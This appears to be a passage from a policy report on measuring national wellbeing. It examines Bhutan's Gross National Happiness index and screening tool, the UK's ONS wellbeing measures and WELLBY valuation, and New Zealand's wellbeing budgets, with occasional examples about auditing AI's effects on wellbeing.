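Changing the cutoff changes the index even when the data stay the same. With a cutoff of 50%, only the bottom group counts as not yet happy, and the index is 0.9361 + (0.0639 × 0.4524), or about 0.97. With a cutoff of 77%, only the top group counts as happy. The other three groups have a combined average score of 63.38%, so the index is 0.0953 + (0.9047 × 0.6338), or about 0.67.

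The same arithmetic works for the earlier surveys.

| Cutoff | 2010 | 2015 | 2022 | Rise since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.023 |
| 66% (official) | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.781 | 0.038 |
| 77% | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.021 |

The index rises between surveys whichever cutoff is used, but the official 66% cutoff gives the largest rise, probably because about 84% of people are in the two groups on either side of it, where small gains move many of them above it. The designers chose this cutoff before they could have known it would give the largest rise. Between 2010 and 2022, the share of people who count as happy rose from 40.9% to 48.1%, while the average person's score, which doesn't depend on a happiness cutoff, rose only from 63.2% to 65.0%.

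Asia News Network (2023) reported the 2022 results by writing that 93.6% of Bhutanese "report feeling happy", while the national broadcaster's headline used a different group: BBS's *Almost 40% Bhutanese extensively happy, finds GNH Index Report* (2023). The 93.6% is everyone except the unhappy group, so it includes the 45.5% who are narrowly happy, whom the index classes as not yet happy. It counts people who had enough on at least half of the weighted indicators, not people who reported feeling happy. The head of the UN Development Programme described the figure correctly in a foreword to *GNH 2022*.

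The index's name makes this mistake easy. The Centre for Public Impact's *Gross National Happiness & policy screening tool in Bhutan* describes the index as "a reflection of citizens' views about their country and themselves", although those views carry only about a fifth of the weight. A person could fall short on every indicator in the psychological wellbeing domain, including life satisfaction and both positive and negative emotions, and still score 88.9% and count as deeply happy. Bhutan's defenders would reply that GNH never meant a pleasant mood. Jigmi Thinley, Bhutan's first elected prime minister, distinguished it from "fleeting, pleasurable 'feel good' moods" and tied it to serving others and living in harmony with nature. That is a coherent idea of a good life, but it would be more accurate to say that the people the index counts as happy have enough of two-thirds of the things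 it measures.

The designers tested the robustness of the 2010 index by changing the cutoff and the weights, then checking how much this altered the ranking of districts and the mix of indicators behind people's shortfalls. They concluded that the method and results were rigorous. These tests are sensible for a government deciding which districts need help and with what. They can't establish how many Bhutanese are happy, because that number necessarily depends on the cutoff. Outside researchers would also be better placed to run them, since Alkire helped to invent the method and the centre's staff designed the index.

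Differences in response rates also weaken comparisons over time. The rate was 84% in 2010, 81% in 2015 and 96.6% in 2022. If the people missed in 2015 had unusually high or low scores, part of the latest change of 0.025 could come from reaching more of them. The rise is still plausible. The Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023) attributes it mainly to better housing, income, schooling, services and literacy, and to a lesser extent to positive emotions, while a number of other indicators got worse. These results don't show which policies, if any, caused the gains.

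### Scoring a policy before approving it

The index comes out only every few years, so it can't help a minister decide on next month's policy. For such decisions, the centre designed a screening tool, which officials use to predict a policy's effects before the government adopts it. *GNH Screening Tool* (Penjore, 2008) describes the original version, in which assessors considered 23 aspects of life, such as equity, pollution, stress, time with family and corruption. The Gross National Happiness Commission, then the government's central planning agency, later used 26. IEEE 7010, a technical standard, recommends a similar assessment for AI.

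Assessors give each item a score from 1 to 4. A 1 means that the policy will probably do harm, a 2 that its effect is unknown, a 3 that it should make no appreciable difference, and a 4 that it will probably help. The assessors' scores for each item are averaged, and the averages are added up. A neutral policy would score 3 on all 26 items, so the pass mark is 78 out of 104. The commission recommended a diverse group of at least 10 to 15 assessors. It also asked them to give reasons on the scoring sheet, and to propose a remedy for anything they scored 1 or 2.

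A harm scores two points below neutral and a benefit only one point above, so a policy needs two expected benefits to offset each expected harm. This is fairly cautious, but a policy that did harm on 8 items and good on the other 18 would still pass with 80 points. Penjore's guide says that a score of 1 means rejection, but its worked example judges the policy by its total score.

More unusually, an unknown effect lowers a policy's score by one point, which Penjore presents as a way to make ministries admit what they don't know. Under the original version, a policy with 11 likely benefits, 12 unknown effects and no known harms would score 68, one point short of passing. An AI adviser for job seekers might well fail, since few officials could say in advance how it would affect stress or discrimination. That would be a good reason to run a trial first, but the rule could also block a useful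 policy simply because it was new.

All of these scores are predictions by officials, who may have an interest in the result. The commission published a rare comparison for a renewable energy policy. The Ministry of Economic Affairs gave its own policy 86.46 and the commission gave it 83.40, both passing scores. A gap of about three points on one policy doesn't prove that ministries overrate their own policies, but a policy that scored 80 with its own ministry would fail if the commission scored it three points lower.

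The ministry's item-by-item scores also show how a total can hide weak points. Seven of its 26 averages were below neutral, and the lowest was 2.40. Both sets of assessors gave scores below 3 for equity, corruption, judicial equality, gender equality and stress. The commission said these needed improvement, but the policy had passed.

### The vote on joining the WTO

The best-known story about the screening tool concerns whether Bhutan should join the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members accept common trade rules. A group of 24 officials discussed the question and voted 19 to 5 in favour. When they considered it again using the tool, they voted 19 to 5 against, so at least 14 of them changed their votes.

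The story is good evidence that a checklist can change a decision. In a general discussion of trade, officials will probably talk mostly about exports and investment. Only a handful of the tool's items are economic, and it makes officials spend as much time on family life, culture and biodiversity. Anyone who believes that governments habitually neglect these subjects will see the reversal as a sign that the tool is working as intended.

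The change in votes isn't evidence that the second vote was right. A different list of items might have produced a different majority, and the penalty for unknown effects counts heavily against something as complicated as a trade agreement. No comparison group voted twice without the tool, so some officials may just have had second thoughts. A better test would have assigned officials at random to decide with or without the tool. Even that would show only whether the tool changes votes, not whether it improves them, because nobody can check predictions about membership while Bhutan isn't a member.

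Penjore's guide includes a hypothetical assessment of the same decision, intended as an illustration and not a study of trade. Four evaluators give membership 61.75 points, below the pass mark of 69. Two of the individual scores, a 5 and a 6, exceed the scale's maximum of 4. Reducing both to 4 would lower the total to 61, so membership would still fail.

Bhutan applied to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1999 and was ready to join in 2009, but the government at the time postponed it. The next government asked officials from two ministries to study the matter again. They recommended joining, but the cabinet declined. According to *Govt says no to WTO for now* in The Bhutanese, the prime minister explained that people saw the WTO as "anti-GNH". The prime minister also doubted that Bhutan had the resources and expertise to benefit. The foreign minister told BBS that it was prudent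 to wait until the private sector had grown. GNH clearly influenced the decision, but so did economic caution, and it is hard to say how much the officials' vote contributed.

Bhutan has since changed course and is now seeking to join the WTO. One reason, according to The Diplomat's *Bhutan’s Long Journey Into the World Trade Organization* (2024), is that Bhutan left the UN's list of least developed countries at the end of 2023 and so loses certain trade privileges. Business Bhutan's *Bhutan Revives WTO Push as 17 Key Accession Documents Near Submission* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had prepared 17 accession documents for the cabinet's approval. The minister in charge called joining "a strategic move" that would benefit future generations. A UN commission and Indian think tanks have been helping officials prepare, according to Global Issues' *Bhutan’s WTO Path* (2026). The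 tool's result evidently did not bind later governments, but the reversal doesn't prove the officials wrong, because Bhutan's economy and trading position have changed since they voted.

### What happened to the commission and its tool

GNH had already lost some of its political prominence by then. Tshering Tobgay, who became prime minister in 2013, gave priority to debt, unemployment, corruption and a shortage of Indian rupees, according to Michael Givel in the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *Journal of Bhutan Studies* (2022). Givel thinks foreign observers exaggerated the change. The commission kept screening policies, and the five-year plan at the time used 20 indicators from the index.

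The government dissolved the commission on 2 October 2022, during a wider reorganisation of the civil service. Passang (2022) reports in *Gross National Happiness Commission officially dissolves* that two of the commission's six divisions, for long-term planning and for research and evaluation, went to the Cabinet Secretariat. The other four went to the Ministry of Finance, and the Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies took over all research on GNH.

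It is unclear whether ministries still use the screening tool. It was still on the commission's website in 2017, when *Interpreting the GNH Determinants From Health Policy Perspective* used it as the basis of a guide for health officials. The announcement of the commission's dissolution did not say who would take it over. The independent second score, which had been the tool's best protection against generous marking, depended on the commission, which no longer exists. *GNH 2022* instead classifies ministries' existing initiatives by how likely they are to have contributed to each indicator. This is still a judgment about plausibility and does not estimate what would have happened without the initiative.

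The planners' priorities have also changed. Ura and colleagues describe the concept for the current five-year plan as a deliberate turn towards the economy, meant to make Bhutan a high-income country within ten years, and they ask where this leaves GNH. Voters do not seem to have rewarded the government for the record index it announced in May 2023, as the ruling party was eliminated in the first round of the election that November. According to BTI's *Country Report 2026* (2026), the party's leaders blamed either frustration over Covid restrictions or a backlash against their overhaul of the bureaucracy.

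### The people missing from the index

Critics of Bhutan's reputation for happiness usually begin with the country's treatment of its Nepali-speaking minority in the south. In the late 1980s the government tightened its citizenship rules and enforced the dress and etiquette of the Buddhist north. Protests followed in 1990, and around 100,000 Nepali speakers were expelled or fled over the next few years. Most spent many years in refugee camps in Nepal before other countries, mainly the United States, took them in.

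The dispute continues. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch protested over the death of Sha Bahadur Gurung, who had spent 35 years in prison after demonstrating for the minority (Bhutan News Network, *HRW Raises Alarm Over Death of Sha Bahadur Gurung*, 2026). In September two Bhutanese groups called on Nepal and Bhutan to resume talks about the refugees (Bhutan News Network, *Rights Groups Urge Nepal and Bhutan to Address Refugee Crisis*, 2026).

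Bhutan has long maintained that many of those who left were illegal immigrants or went voluntarily. At a review by the UN Human Rights Council, its delegation described the country as multi-ethnic and said non-discrimination was consistent with GNH. In a more recent report to the UN, the Government of Bhutan (2025) points to the constitution's ban on discrimination by race, language or religion. It also asks critics to consider its position as a tiny country. *Bhutan UPR Outcomes* (2025) calls sovereignty, peace and security "the supreme priority", and says the government fully supported 124 of the 202 recommendations it received and partly supported another 11. The constitutional guarantees matter to the Nepali speakers who live in Bhutan today, but they don't address the complaint of those who lost their homes before the constitution existed.

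The index can't settle this dispute, because its first usable survey took place about twenty years after the expulsions and included only people living in Bhutan. The surveys do include the communities that stayed. About 12% of respondents in 2022 were Hindu, as are many Nepali speakers, and southern districts appear at both ends of the rankings, with Dagana scoring 0.851 and Samtse 0.731. But *GNH 2022* breaks down its main results by district, sex, age, marital status and occupation, not by ethnic group, so a minority could be doing badly without it showing in the published averages.

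The choice of indicators also favours one side of the old conflict. Traditional etiquette, or Driglam Namzha, carries 20% of the culture domain, and the survey asks people how important they think it is. A southerner who resented the code in 1990 and still does might lose 2.2 percentage points for it. Fundamental rights carry half as much weight, and freedom from discrimination is only one of the seven rights in that indicator. Similarly, if an auditor let an AI company choose the criteria, the company might leave out what its critics cared about most.

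Emigration also removes people from the surveyed population, though less violently. Many young and educated Bhutanese have moved abroad, above all to Australia. Suppose that 5% of the population left after the 2022 survey, and that all of them were in the not-yet-happy group and had its average score. The share of happy people among those who stayed would rise from 48.1% to 50.6%, and the index would rise from 0.781 to 0.792. This increase in the index would equal more than two-fifths of its official rise between 2015 and 2022, even though no one in Bhutan would be better off. If the emigrants all came from the happy group instead, the index would fall to 0.770.

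It isn't obvious which case is closer to the truth. Emigrants with degrees easily pass the thresholds for literacy and schooling, but people who are content with their work and income have less reason to leave. The money emigrants send home may also lift their relatives over the income threshold. For the 2022 survey, the centre's staff revised the household lists in the sampled areas to account for migration. The revised lists show more accurately who lives in Bhutan now, but not how the people who left would have answered. An AI company that surveys only its current users has the same problem, because people the product made miserable may have stopped using it.

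Much of the recent emigration came after the interviews of April to July 2022, so it probably explains little of the rise to 0.781. It could have a larger effect on the result of the next survey, which the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies is preparing for 2027. The centre has invited the public to comment on the questionnaire. To separate real improvement from the effect of departures, it would need to trace people it interviewed in 2022, including those who now live in Australia, and ask them the same questions again. The United Nations University plans to test an adapted version of the framework outside Bhutan, according to BBS's *Workshop explores global alliance for GNH-inspired development*.

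## What do the UK's national wellbeing measures show?

The UK publishes several dozen wellbeing measures side by side, without combining them into a single index like Bhutan's, which requires readers to accept its weights and cutoffs. Readers of the UK measures have to judge overall wellbeing for themselves and choose which year to compare the figures with.

### From a public debate to 60 measures

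In 2010 the prime minister, David Cameron, promised to measure the country's progress "by how our lives are improving" as well as by economic growth (*Wellbeing Policy and Analysis*, 2013). The ONS launched a programme that November and asked the public, "What matters to you?" It received more than 34,000 responses, according to its *UK Measures of National Well-being framework user guide* (2026). The ONS used these responses, further research and expert advice to choose ten areas of life: personal wellbeing, relationships, health, what people do, where they live, personal finance, education and skills, the economy, governance and the environment.

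The four personal wellbeing questions cover life satisfaction, how worthwhile people find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt the day before. On a scale of 0 to 10, the dashboard reports the share of people who answer 0 to 4 on the first three questions or 6 to 10 on anxiety. This draws attention to people who are struggling, but it misses changes among the large majority who rate their satisfaction at 5 or above.

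The ONS paused its updates to the measures in 2020 because of the pandemic and didn't resume them until August 2022. It then reviewed all 44 measures. It surveyed the public, and also commissioned focus groups with LGBT+, Black and Arab adults because these groups were more likely to report low wellbeing. In July 2023 the ONS removed six measures and added 22, bringing the total to 60. The new ones included hope for the future, fair treatment by society, the gender pay gap and satisfaction with the police. Only 28 of the 60 covered the whole United Kingdom, and four covered England alone.

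### Why the ONS cut back

The larger dashboard was hard to maintain because its figures came from many surveys and departments that published at different times, and the ONS was trying to update it every quarter. Heys (2026), in *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being*, explains that this put considerable pressure on analysts and produced data that was "incredibly hard to interpret". If only 30 of the 60 measures had new figures and all 30 pointed the same way, nobody could tell whether the other 30 would too.

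The ONS was also under pressure to repair its economic statistics. In a letter quoted by Beyond the Vote (2025), James Murray, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, told a parliamentary committee that the declining quality of these statistics was significantly affecting policy-making. Heys describes the change to the wellbeing measures as part of a wider effort to publish less and focus on the most critical statistics.

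Since February 2026 the ONS has updated the full dashboard, now 59 measures, only once a year. It also publishes seven headline measures every quarter, which do not include loneliness. To qualify as a headline measure, a measure had to be available quarterly, cover at least Great Britain, meet statistical standards, be broadly comparable with other countries' figures and be easy for the public to understand. These practical criteria favour whatever the ONS can already measure quickly.

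At the start of December 2026, the latest headline figures were those in the ONS bulletin of 18 September. The next bulletin is due that month.

| Headline measure | Latest figure | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with low life satisfaction | 5.0% (January to March 2026) | 6.4% (April to June 2021) | Better |
| Adults in good or very good health | 70.5% (April to June 2026) | 74.5% five years earlier | Worse |
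| People aged 16 to 24 not in education, employment or training (NEET) | 13.0% (April to June 2026) | 9.7% five years earlier | Worse |
| Adults who trust most other people | 65.3% (June 2026) | A year earlier | No significant change |
| Adults who trust the UK government | 25.1% (June 2026) | A year earlier | No significant change |
| GDP per head | April to June 2026 | A year earlier | Better, up 1.0% |
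| Share of energy from low-carbon sources | 21.2% (January to March 2026) | 18.9% five years earlier | Better |

Between February and September, the ONS changed its environmental measure from greenhouse gas emissions per head to low-carbon energy. By February, it had already paused its quarterly emissions estimates to save effort.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Average life satisfaction is 7.5, which is higher than in early 2021 but lower than in early 2019, so a politician could truthfully say that it has risen or that it has fallen. The share of people reporting low satisfaction, which comes from the same survey question, is 5.0%, not significantly different from early 2019. The average can fall while this share stays about the same if enough people who used to answer 8 or 9 now answer 7 or 8. A small share is also harder to measure precisely, so a real change may not be statistically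 significant.

The ONS normally assesses long-term change by comparing each figure with the one from five years earlier. This prevents anyone from picking a convenient baseline, but the baseline year may still be unusual. In May 2024 the ONS reported that 5.8% of adults had low life satisfaction in the last quarter of 2023, up from 4.4% five years before. The British Safety Council covered the report under the headline *UK population becoming more anxious and less satisfied, ONS wellbeing report shows*. The ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) gave a figure of 4.9% for the last quarter of 2025 and classed it as a long-term improvement. Satisfaction had recovered somewhat since 2023, but the baseline had also moved from 2018 to the last quarter of 2020, during the pandemic. The latest figure was still half a percentage point worse than the 2018 baseline. The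 ONS warned that the improvement partly reflected recovery from an unusual period.

The baseline had the opposite effect on the NEET figures. In February 2026 ONS statisticians compared the rate of 12.8% in late 2025 with 11.7% in late 2020 and found no significant long-term change. In September they reported that the rate had got worse. The latest rate was only 0.2 points higher than in February's bulletin, but the new baseline, from mid-2021, was 2 points lower, at an unusually low 9.7%.

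GDP per head looks strongest of all if the comparison starts in the pandemic. In early 2026 it was 11.6% higher than in early 2021, when much of the economy was closed. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 2.2% above its level before the pandemic. The headline bulletin avoids this problem by comparing GDP with the previous year, so its "long-term" assessments cover only one year for GDP, compared with five for health.

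A reader judging the government elected in July 2024 would want figures from just before the election, which none of these baselines provides.

### Adding up the rises and falls

In the September table, three measures improved, two worsened and two were unchanged. This count gives every measure equal weight, so a small increase in low-carbon energy cancels out a four-point fall in the share of adults in good health. The ONS summarises progress as something that "has not been consistent".

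The measures on the full dashboard are mixed. Satisfaction with the healthcare system rose from 50.1% to 57.2% between March 2025 and March 2026, but people's own health had been getting worse over the longer term. Boys born in 2022 to 2024 could expect 60.7 years of good health, compared with 62.7 years about a decade earlier, and the fall for girls was larger, from 63.7 to 60.9. Growth was higher and inflation lower than a year earlier, yet consumer confidence in April 2026 was at its lowest since October 2023. The share of adults who felt they belonged to their neighbourhood rose from 53.3% to 63.6% in ten months. That would be remarkable if it were entirely real, and another round or two of the survey would help to show whether it was.

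Even measures of similar things can show opposite trends. In late 2025, 23.6% of adults reported high anxiety on the previous day, a lower share than in late 2020. On a separate mental health questionnaire, 24.6% of adults showed some evidence of depression or anxiety in 2023 and 2024, up from 19.7% in 2018 to 2019. The two measures use different questions, baselines and dates, so they can both be correct. Someone could therefore cite an official figure to argue either that the nation's mental health was improving or that it was getting worse.

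Carnegie UK, a foundation that campaigns for governments to make wellbeing their main aim, responded to the February figures with *Life in UK not improving for average person, official statistics show* (2026). Its title is a fair summary of health and life satisfaction since before the pandemic, though not of every measure. The foundation also welcomed the shorter set of headline measures as easier to understand.

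### What a point of life satisfaction is worth

The Treasury has a way of adding up at least some of these gains and losses, which is to convert them into money. Its Green Book tells officials how to compare the costs and benefits of a proposal before the government approves it. Since 2021, supplementary guidance has let them include life satisfaction by using the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The calculation is

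value = change in life satisfaction × years it lasts × people affected × £13,000

If the employment office's AI adviser raises job seekers' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for six months, the gain is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × £13,000, or £1,300 per person, and £1.3 million for the 1,000 people who received it. If the adviser cost £400 per person, it would be good value. The Treasury's low and high prices give a range from £1,000 to £1,600 per person, which is still well above the cost. The uncertainty about the effect matters far more here than the uncertainty about the price. The confidence interval for the effect ran from 0.02 to 0.38 points, which at £13,000 per WELLBY is worth £130 to £2,470 per person. At the low end, the adviser would cost about three times what it was worth.

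Officials derived the low price of a WELLBY, £10,000, from the price the government already used for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A QALY is a year of life in full health, and the National Health Service and several departments use it to value treatments. It was worth about £70,000 in 2019 prices, so the low price implies that a year in full health is worth about seven points of life satisfaction. With five points instead, the low price would be £14,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) acknowledges uncertainty about which points on the scale to use. The high price comes from research on how much people would pay for greater life satisfaction, and £13,000 is halfway between the two prices.

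The paper also considered working out the price from the effect of income on life satisfaction. This method assumes that each percentage increase in income adds about the same amount of satisfaction, whether a person is rich or poor:

life satisfaction = *a* + *b* × ln(income)

For small changes, one point is then worth roughly a person's income divided by *b*, so the less money affects satisfaction, the more money it takes to make up for a lost point. The paper describes values of *b* between 0.35 and 0.50 as the most robust estimates of the long-run causal effect. A WELLBY is worth about £80,000, six times the official price, if *b* is 0.35, and about £14,000 if *b* is 1.96, the highest value in the paper.

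Officials rejected the £80,000 figure partly because it would value a one-point gain lasting a year at more than a whole year of life. That looks absurd, but the official value of a year of life could also be too low. They also preferred a single fixed price because it is easier to use and gives a loss of 0.7 points for one person the same value as a loss of 0.1 points for each of seven people. The income method gives more weight to the single large loss. The paper says that its preferred approach "may be conservative". That approach also assumes that every point on the scale represents an equal amount of satisfaction, which is questionable for the reasons given earlier.

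The monetary value placed on a WELLBY could change the result of an audit of workplace AI. A system might raise a worker's pay by £5,000 a year but make the job duller and more closely supervised, lowering the worker's life satisfaction by 0.2 points, apart from any effect of the extra money. That loss is worth £2,600 at £13,000 per WELLBY, which leaves the worker better off overall, but £16,000 at £80,000 per WELLBY, which means the system does more harm than good.

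### Evidence the Treasury will accept

The guidance sets stricter standards for causal claims than for prices. It expresses most confidence in well-designed randomised trials and natural experiments, and less in one-off comparisons of people who made different deliberate choices, such as what to eat or buy. Using a chatbot is also a deliberate choice. The guidance expresses "almost no confidence" in very small trials of fairly trivial changes that use error-prone measures.

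Researchers working for Anglian Water, a water company, matched answers to the ONS's Annual Population Survey with records of floods, and found that sewage flooding inside a home lowered life satisfaction by about 0.5 points. An auditor of AI would need a similar link between official wellbeing data and a company's own records of exposure. Comparing people who were exposed with people who weren't is more convincing for floods than it would be for chatbots, because people don't choose to be flooded. Even so, the researchers warned that unobserved differences might have affected the result.

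For six months of flooding, the basic formula gives a loss of about £3,300 per person, while the guidance puts the loss at £145,220 per property. The guidance refers readers to the company's study for the steps in between. A separate survey of what customers would pay to avoid such a flood gave £101,500, which is of the same order as the official figure. Even so, an auditor should publish every step of a calculation that multiplies the starting figure by 44.

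Government analysts have used WELLBYs to value culture and heritage, among other things. OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* also describes a 2022 strategy for reducing regional inequality. The strategy estimated that raising the least satisfied quarter of places to the national average would be worth £57 billion to £92 billion. Dividing those figures by the low and high prices of a WELLBY gives about 5.7 million WELLBYs in both cases, so the range seems to reflect only the difference in price. The estimate does not show whether any policy could achieve such a rise, or what it would cost.

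HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) keeps the WELLBY and refers officials to the 2021 guidance for its value. In June, an MP asked whether the Treasury would update that guidance, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, replied that the new edition "reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing" and offered a meeting with a minister, but did not announce an update.

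### Do departments use the measures?

Carnegie UK has complained for some time that the UK's national wellbeing measures mostly don't influence government decisions. *Why wellbeing must drive government decisions* (Davidson, 2025) argues that there is "no shortage of data" and that the failure lies in applying it. Where Whitehall departments have paid attention to the measures, they have concentrated on the four personal wellbeing questions and neglected the rest of the dashboard. Davidson's later essay, *From measuring what matters to governing with what we measure*, calls the framework "largely unmoored from policy governance". It proposes that departments say in advance how major policies should improve wellbeing, and that the government report regularly to Parliament on a few priority measures, with independent scrutiny.

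The government says that it does use the data. In December 2025 Murray told Parliament that the Treasury "does use wellbeing metrics in policy development", but gave no examples, according to Parallel Parliament's *Fiscal Policy* (2025). In April 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP Roz Savage said that the measures sat on the ONS website "almost entirely ignored by Government". Torsten Bell, a Treasury minister who had done research on wellbeing data, replied that ministers look at a wide range of indicators, and that the strongest lesson from wellbeing research is that people need a decent income and good health (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said the government was acting on this by ending the two-child limit on benefits and spending more on the health service. Bell also argued that Savage's speech had neglected the great harm that weak growth had done to ordinary people over the previous 15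 years.

Bell was right that a government can improve wellbeing without consulting a dashboard, and mentioned using healthy life expectancy, one of the ONS measures, in work on pensions. But governments spent money on benefits and hospitals long before the ONS measures began in 2011. Neither minister named a decision that would have gone differently without them, which is what the critics are asking for. The Treasury's guidance gives wellbeing a more definite role in appraisal, and a network of analysts from different departments meets to discuss its use. But the What Works Centre for Wellbeing, which promoted the guidance to officials, closed in 2024.

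Stronger legal duties may not be enough to change this. Wales has required public bodies to pursue wellbeing goals since 2015, with a commissioner to advise them and a role for the national auditor. Davidson, who wants Westminster to learn from the Welsh model, concedes that it has changed less than many people hoped. One reason given is that the law is broad and sometimes abstract, which makes it hard to say when a public body has failed.

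### Which measures might AI move?

The NEET rate is an obvious place to look for effects of AI, because employers might use AI for work they once gave to school-leavers and graduates. About 957,000 young people were NEET at the end of 2025, and the rate has tended to rise since 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the rate had already climbed from 9.7% in mid-2021 to 11.7% by late 2022, more than half of its total rise to 13.0%. AI may have contributed to the later part of the rise, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

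AI could affect trust by making convincing fakes and frauds cheaper to produce, or by helping people check what they read. Such effects would be hard to detect in trust in the government, which changes a lot for other reasons. It was 27.6% after the 2024 election, 21.9% around the end of 2025, 29.2% in March 2026 and 25.1% in June. Trust in other people is steadier, and about two-thirds of adults say they trust most others.

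Even the direction of AI's effect on loneliness is uncertain. A companion chatbot might comfort someone who has nobody to talk to, or take up evenings that another person would have spent with friends. In April 2026, 6.1% of adults felt lonely often or always, with no significant change over one year or five. If AI made some people lonelier and others less lonely, this figure could stay the same. Answers to the anxiety question might reflect fears of losing jobs to AI, even among people who never use it, but the question covers only how anxious people felt yesterday, not why.

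None of the dashboard's measures covers AI use. The closest measure is the share of adults without internet access, which fell from 10.7% in 2020 to 4.9% in 2025. The ONS breaks its wellbeing figures down by country, region, age and sex, but not by whether people use chatbots.

The ONS could probably collect data linking AI use and wellbeing at modest cost. Its Opinions and Lifestyle Survey already asks about loneliness and trust, and in 2023 it also asked adults about AI. However, the national wellbeing programme doesn't publish results that link the two, and it is unclear whether any official British survey regularly asks the same people about both their AI use and wellbeing.

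## What did New Zealand's wellbeing budgets change, and why was the law repealed?

New Zealand connected wellbeing data to public spending more directly than Britain has. In 2019 its government organised the budget around wellbeing priorities, and in 2020 Parliament required later budgets to have wellbeing objectives. That law was in force from 1 July 2020 until 1 July 2026.

### From a framework to five priorities

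The New Zealand Treasury, the government's economic and financial adviser, began developing its Living Standards Framework around 2011, when the centre-right National Party was in power. One part of the framework covers how people live now, in 12 domains such as health, housing and social connections. Another covers four "capitals" that future living standards depend on: natural (such as forests), human (such as people's skills), social, and financial and physical. Together, the two parts can show whether a country is living well by using up what later generations will need. The government doesn't own most of this capital, so the Treasury expected much of the government's role to be making rules, for example on employment and trade (RNZ, 2018).

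In December 2018 the Treasury published the framework's figures as a dashboard. According to What Works Wellbeing, an independent expert had proposed indicators and the Treasury had asked the public to comment on them. A week later the finance minister, Labour's Grant Robertson, used the figures in a short "wellbeing outlook". Smellie's *Robertson unveils first ‘wellbeing outlook’ ahead of 2019 Budget* reported that the outlook concluded New Zealanders had high wellbeing overall, but included a warning about young people.

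Robertson also announced five priorities for the 2019 Budget: moving to a low-emissions economy, making the country more productive, lifting Māori and Pacific incomes and skills, reducing child poverty, and supporting mental wellbeing, especially among people under 24. The NZ Herald quoted him as saying that ministers and officials had chosen them using the framework and evidence from science advisers and experts in each field.

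Victoria University of Wellington's *Living Standards Framework dashboard* (2018) found that the dashboard data gave the strongest support to the priorities on Māori and Pacific people, children and mental health. Māori were more likely than the rest of the population to have poor outcomes in all 12 domains, and sole parents did about as badly. The data also showed serious problems with housing, which was not one of the five priorities, although the government said that evidence on housing had "strongly influenced the priorities". The Conversation found it unclear how Robertson had arrived at the list, and pointed out that the previous government had set similar targets for vulnerable children, skills and crime. Choosing among the problems a dashboard shows takes the same kind of judgement as choosing the weights in an index.

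### How ministries argued for money

The government told every minister to direct their budget bids (requests for money) at the five priorities. It gave precedence to joint bids from several agencies with benefits for later generations, according to its own account in Carnegie UK's *Putting Wellbeing at the heart of government*. The paperwork also changed. A 2021 bid by the Ministry of Social Development to raise the main welfare benefits has a section headed "Wellbeing impacts & risks".

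In *A Black Box Wellbeing Budget*, Patterson expected clearer rules but concluded, from a diagram deep in the budget documents, that the process amounted to "collaborative horse-trading between Ministers" and was less objective than the one it replaced. Ministers in any cabinet bargain over money, so it is more useful to ask whether the new evidence changed what they agreed on.

Some of that evidence came from CBAx, a spreadsheet that the Treasury introduced in 2015, four years before the first wellbeing budget. It contains nearly 300 ready-made values for the effects of policies, arranged under the framework's 12 domains, as Carnegie UK describes. They include wellbeing-adjusted life years, which resemble the British WELLBY. A ministry estimates how many people a policy will affect, by how much and for how long, and the spreadsheet helps to turn this into a net present value:

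net present value = sum over all years *t* of (benefits − costs) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the discount rate, which makes benefits count for less the later they arrive. The Treasury's *CBAx Tool User Guidance* (2024) asks agencies to take a broad view of effects on wellbeing, put money values on the main ones where possible, and disclose their assumptions.

*Valuing impacts*, an article in *Policy Quarterly*, reports that a 2018 review found cost-benefit analysis in budget bids had improved since the CBAx tool was introduced. The Treasury's *Treasury staff insight* says the tool makes people think harder about how a policy is supposed to work, but acknowledges a public debate before the 2019 Budget about how robust its values were. NZIER, an economics consultancy, warned in a review that agencies had an incentive to add "benefit estimates of dubious quality" until the total was positive.

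A single assumption can turn a programme's net present value from negative to positive. Suppose a ministry proposes a programme that costs NZ$10 million and has good evidence for benefits worth NZ$9 million, both in today's money. Its net present value is −NZ$1 million. The ministry then assumes that 5,000 relatives of the participants will feel less lonely, and values this at NZ$300 each. The extra NZ$1.5 million raises the net present value to NZ$0.5 million, although the ministry has learned nothing new about the programme. NZIER recommended that the Treasury pay more attention to the quality of the inputs and less to the final figure.

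### Following the mental health money

The 2019 Budget committed NZ$1.9 billion to mental health, with the stated aim of improving mental wellbeing for all New Zealanders and a special focus on people under 24. The health minister shared responsibility for the package with the ministers for housing, prisons, police, and Māori and Pacific affairs. This made sense because bad housing or a prison sentence can harm a person's mental health, but it also made it harder to tell which part of the package had caused any later improvement.

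The day after the Budget, Crampton (2019) wrote in *Delivering Wellbeing* that it was "far weaker on evaluation" than the government's talk of evidence had suggested. Without evaluation, nobody could tell whether the spending had caused an improvement in mental health, or which providers were responsible. Crampton was an economist at the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank funded mainly by large businesses.

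Auditors could later check whether ministers had spent the money as promised, how many people had used the new services, and what had happened to the nation's mental health. Three years after the Budget, the Treasury still listed mental wellbeing among the country's main problems. That doesn't show that the package failed, because the pandemic began within a year of the Budget and people's mental health might have been worse without the extra services. If the government had launched the services in stages, choosing at random which districts went first, auditors could have compared districts that had them with districts still waiting.

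It is also unclear how much of the money was due to wellbeing budgeting. A government inquiry had already called for a large expansion of mental health services in late 2018, so an ordinary budget from the same ministers might well have included a similar package.

### What the 2020 law required

In June 2020 Parliament wrote part of this approach into the Public Finance Act, which sets the rules for government borrowing, spending and reporting. National and its ally ACT voted against the change, which they had called gesture politics when the bill was introduced, according to The Hugo Group.

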